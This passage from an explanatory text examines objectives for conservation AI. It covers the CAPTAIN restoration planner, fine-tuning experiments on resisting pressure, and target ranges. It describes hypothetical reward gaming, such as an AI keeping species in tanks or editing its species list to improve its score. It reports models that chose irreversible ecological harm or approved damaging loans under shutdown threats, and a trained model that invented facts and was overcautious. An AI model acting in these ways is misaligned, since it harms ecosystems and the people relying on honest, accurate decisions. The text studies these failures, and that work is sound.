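where the *w*'s are weights that the researchers set. The biodiversity term contains further weights. Restoring a given share of a critically endangered species' population counts 64 times as much as restoring the same share of a common species' population.

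The team kept the weight on savings at 0.5 and divided the other 0.5 between carbon and biodiversity in five ways. They ran each version on 100 simulated landscapes with 500 species, restoring about 30% of the land. Putting the full 0.5 on carbon raised stored carbon by 24% and reduced extinction risk for an average of 150 species. Putting it all on biodiversity raised stored carbon by only 11%. The four versions that gave biodiversity any weight, even just 0.1, reduced extinction risk for an average of 354 to 378 species.

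The team also used real data on 3,789 kinds of tree and shrub in the Atlantic Forest of South America, but had to estimate growth rates and some other facts. The ranges come from 30 runs with different estimates.

| What the program rewarded, besides low cost | Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | Species found only outside the restored areas |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 69–70 | 42–55 |
| Carbon and biodiversity equally | 54–59 | 3–16 |
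| Biodiversity | 30–37 | 2–8 |

Only about a third of the areas chosen for carbon were also in the plan for biodiversity. The middle plan gives up less than a quarter of the carbon and leaves out far fewer species. That looks like a good compromise, but people still have to decide whether the extra species are worth the lost carbon, as with the dam and the wind turbines in the river valley. Sustainability in the Digital Age describes a similar project for Canada and gives another example of conflicting goals, in which people manage a wetland to keep its water stable but it ranks poorly for carbon storage.

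The measure of success also favours the program's own actions. CAPTAIN lowers a species' official risk as restored land makes up more of its natural range, and the model assumes that restoration removes all disturbance at once. Real land recovers more slowly and sometimes not at all, so a species' official risk could fall before the land has recovered.

### Why a narrow task is safer

CAPTAIN can be useful despite such flaws because people make the most important decisions before it runs. They choose the reward and the budget, and the program only selects areas on a map. In the restoration simulations, the team excluded the most expensive 5% of the land to represent places where restoration would mean moving people or infrastructure. Officials can also reject the map if it is bad.

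An AI with a general mandate to minimize extinctions would have many more options than a program that can only select areas on a map. It could keep a few members of each species in tanks and greenhouses and stop protecting their habitats. It could also drive farmers off their land or change the list of species it was supposed to save. Any of these might improve its score. A planner who uses the map program to choose reserves may never think to rule them out, because the program can't do them.

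Limits on what the program can do don't fix a bad measure. The version that maximized protected area stayed within its budget and used only permitted actions, but it still lost more species than random choice. The problem was easy to find because the researchers could compare its results with those of other strategies before anyone bought land.

### Teaching a language model to be careful

Bioaligned Labs, a research organization, has tried to make language models more careful with living things without giving them an ecological score to maximize. Its first attempt, in *Bioalignment* (2026), measured whether models favoured biological or synthetic solutions to engineering problems. Each model estimated the chance *p* that a technical approach would succeed and the return *b* if it did. The researchers turned these into a bet using a formula from gambling theory:

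f = p − (1 − p)/b

For example, if an approach has a 60% chance of success and a return of 2, the right bet is 0.6 − 0.4/2, or 40% of the available money. A model that bet more on biological approaches counted as more "bioaligned".

But a model can admire spider silk as a material and still approve clearing a forest. The lab's researchers, Trent Northen and Mingxun Wang, abandoned the measure in October 2026. *Teach reality, not ethics* (Northen and Wang, 2026) explains that nobody had shown that the measure predicted behaviour, and that its result for one model was in the wrong direction.

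In their newer test, reported in *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) looked at decisions. They further trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on text about how the welfare of people, the biosphere and AI depend on one another. The text included adapted World Bank project evaluations. They made three versions, with light, medium and heavy training.

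The models then faced 22 decisions in which at least one option was good for everyone involved and another brought a quick gain but did irreversible harm. Each decision came at six levels of pressure, starting with a neutral request. Higher levels used instructions to care about only one performance figure, threats of shutdown, or instructions to ignore side effects, and the sixth level was harsher still. The table shows how many times out of 22 each version chose an option that did irreversible harm.

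| Version | Neutral request | Threat of shutdown | Told to ignore side effects | Maximum pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Light training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Heavy training | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The untrained model gave the environmentally friendly answer every time when nothing was at stake, but chose irreversible harm in 64% to 77% of cases at the two highest levels of stakes. All three trained versions did much better. They also went ahead every time in 16 other scenarios where that was the right choice, such as controlling crop pests, so they weren't just refusing everything.

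Northen and Wang expected the heaviest training to produce the most robust of the three versions, but it produced the least robust. They speculate that it made the model fragile and less able to reason. However, all the versions scored the same on a 50-question test of general knowledge, so any such damage was too small or too specific for that test to detect. The amount of training was also not the only difference between the versions. Training for the two heavier versions gave extra weight to the words that expressed a decision and added stories about recovery from harm, and the heaviest also used a larger set of new parameters.

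The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Northen and Wang trained each version only once. When the models could reason in writing before they chose, the light version still did best, but at maximum pressure the medium version chose harm 11 times and the heavy version 9. Even changing the software that ran the untrained model lowered its average rate of harmful choices across the six levels from 25% to about 20%, a shift two thirds as large as the gap between the light and heavy versions. The difference between the untrained model and the light version is much bigger and so more convincing.

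### Loans, coral and hungry children

*Teach reality, not ethics* describes similar training on five models. In one test, models decided how much of a resource to take from harmful and harmless sources. Llama-3.3-70B made 70 harmful decisions out of 300 before training and none afterwards. The gains varied a lot between models and tests. Phi-4 improved from 52 harmful decisions to 6 on this test but barely improved when it had to choose from a list of options.

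Northen and Wang tested whether any extra training on thoughtful prose would have the same effect by training a smaller model on either the ecological documents or neutral documents of similar length and style that left out living things. Before this training, the model found the option that was good for everyone in 22 of 40 scenarios, compared with 33 after the ecological documents and 17 after the neutral ones. This supports the claim that the content mattered, though it was one run on one model.

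They also tested whether the training affected a more realistic decision. A model acted as a risk analyst at a lender and read 27 proposals that would do serious, lasting ecological harm. The proposals never named the harm; one described pieces of cold-water coral brought up by a trawler only as broken "bushes" and glassy "vase shapes". Without pressure, the untrained model declined 99% of the proposals and the trained one 74%, mostly approving the rest with conditions. When the instructions threatened to shut the model down unless it approved enough loans, the untrained model declined 16% and the trained one 72%.

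Under that pressure, the untrained model recognized that the trawler was probably damaging coral, but called this "irrelevant to our current operational mandate" and approved the loan. The trained version declined the same loan, noting that the coral would take far longer to recover than the loan would last.

The trained model invented facts, such as species names and legal protections, in about a quarter of the responses that Northen and Wang checked, compared with one in six for the untrained model. It was also overcautious about reasonable proposals three times as often. Northen and Wang had no version of this model trained on neutral documents, so they can't rule out that other training would have made it equally resistant to pressure.

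These experiments test whether a model keeps a disposition that people chose for it, not whether it has found a goal in nature. Northen and Wang decided which outcomes counted as harmful. In their resource test, taking any timber from the harmful source was a failure, but taking up to half the water supply was acceptable. They also removed source material that implied the world would be better without people. In one scenario, children would go hungry that night unless the model drew fully on an ecologically damaging source, and the correct answer was to feed them. All four trained models they report on fed the children at every level of pressure. The untrained models did too, so this shows only that the training hadn't made them worse.

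The training documents also present living systems as useful to AI because they are a source of ideas for materials, energy and algorithms. Northen and Wang think this will make the disposition last, because a model would have its own reason to protect nature. But like the machines in Lovelock's forecast, the model would have that reason only while it needed living things. An AI that had recorded a frog's chemistry, or could design better chemicals itself, would no longer have this reason to protect the frog.

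### Targets with two ends

Developers can still borrow from living things the idea of a target with both a lower and an upper limit. An animal needs enough water, warmth and salt, but too much of any of them can kill it. A target with both limits gives an AI a point at which to stop, whereas an AI told to maximize something always has a reason to get more.

Suppose an AI divides 10 units of river water a day between a marsh that needs 6 and a farm that needs 8. If it earns 1 point for each unit it sends to the marsh and 1.1 for each unit it sends to the farm, it will send all 10 to the farm. The farm gets more than it needs and the marsh dries out. Now suppose the AI instead minimizes

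(marsh − 6)² + (farm − 8)²

The AI will send 4 units to the marsh and 6 to the farm, leaving each 2 short. The total penalty is 8, compared with 40 for sending everything to the farm. Squaring makes one large shortage worse than two small ones, so the AI can't easily sacrifice one side for the other. If the river supplies 20 units, the AI will meet both needs and leave the remaining 6 in the river.

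Researchers have built simple agents that must balance several needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an agent moves around a map with several resources, and each of its internal needs has a target level. If it stays where one resource is plentiful, it meets that need while its levels of the other resources fall. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), two agents must maintain their energy, and the researchers link one agent's internal state to its partner's. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move until its partner feeds it. Developers could similarly link an AI's targets to the oxygen in a river, but they would have to build that link themselves.

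An AI given a target range won't necessarily stay within it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested the common assumption that language models are less prone to runaway optimization than other AI agents because they work by predicting text. They gave language models long tasks, such as sustaining a renewable resource or holding one or several quantities near their targets. Such tasks can reveal failures that a single question would miss, since a model may manage a fishery sensibly for 20 seasons and empty it in the next.

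Even an AI that kept a measure within its target range could do harm. If it had to keep a lake's level within ten centimetres, it might try to control every dam and farm upstream to make success more certain. Some ecosystems also need to vary. Many marsh plants germinate only when the water drops and exposes the mud, so an AI that held the water steady could slowly kill the marsh it was protecting. Stability can also be the wrong target, since a polluted lake can be as stable as a clean one.

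Some concerns may not belong in a score. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't combine goals and constraints in a single weighted sum, and that some conflicts call for consent, outside review or cautious defaults. On the peat farm, people could require at least 200 species and at least 90,000 tonnes of carbon. Only the bog meets both conditions. If they raised the species minimum to 300, no plan would pass, and the AI should ask them what to give up instead of deciding for itself.

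Animals also have to avoid losses they can't recover from, such as starvation. Economists have a related argument for delaying irreversible decisions. Suppose draining a marsh would bring a benefit of 100, and the marsh is equally likely to turn out to be worth 180 or nothing if left undrained. Draining it now has an expected value of 100 − 90, or 10. If people wait until they know what the marsh is worth, the delay cuts the benefit of draining to 80, but they will drain it only if it is worthless. Waiting therefore has an expected value of half of 80, or 40, which is 30 more than draining now.

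Waiting helps only if people will learn something in the meantime and the delay does no irreversible harm. Delay would do such harm to the hungry children. On the peat farm, waiting favours keeping the bog, because the owners could still drain it later to plant conifers or sow a meadow. But if they chose the meadow and regretted it after 50 years, a new bog that stored a quarter of a tonne of carbon per hectare each year would need more than 1,200 years to make up the difference.
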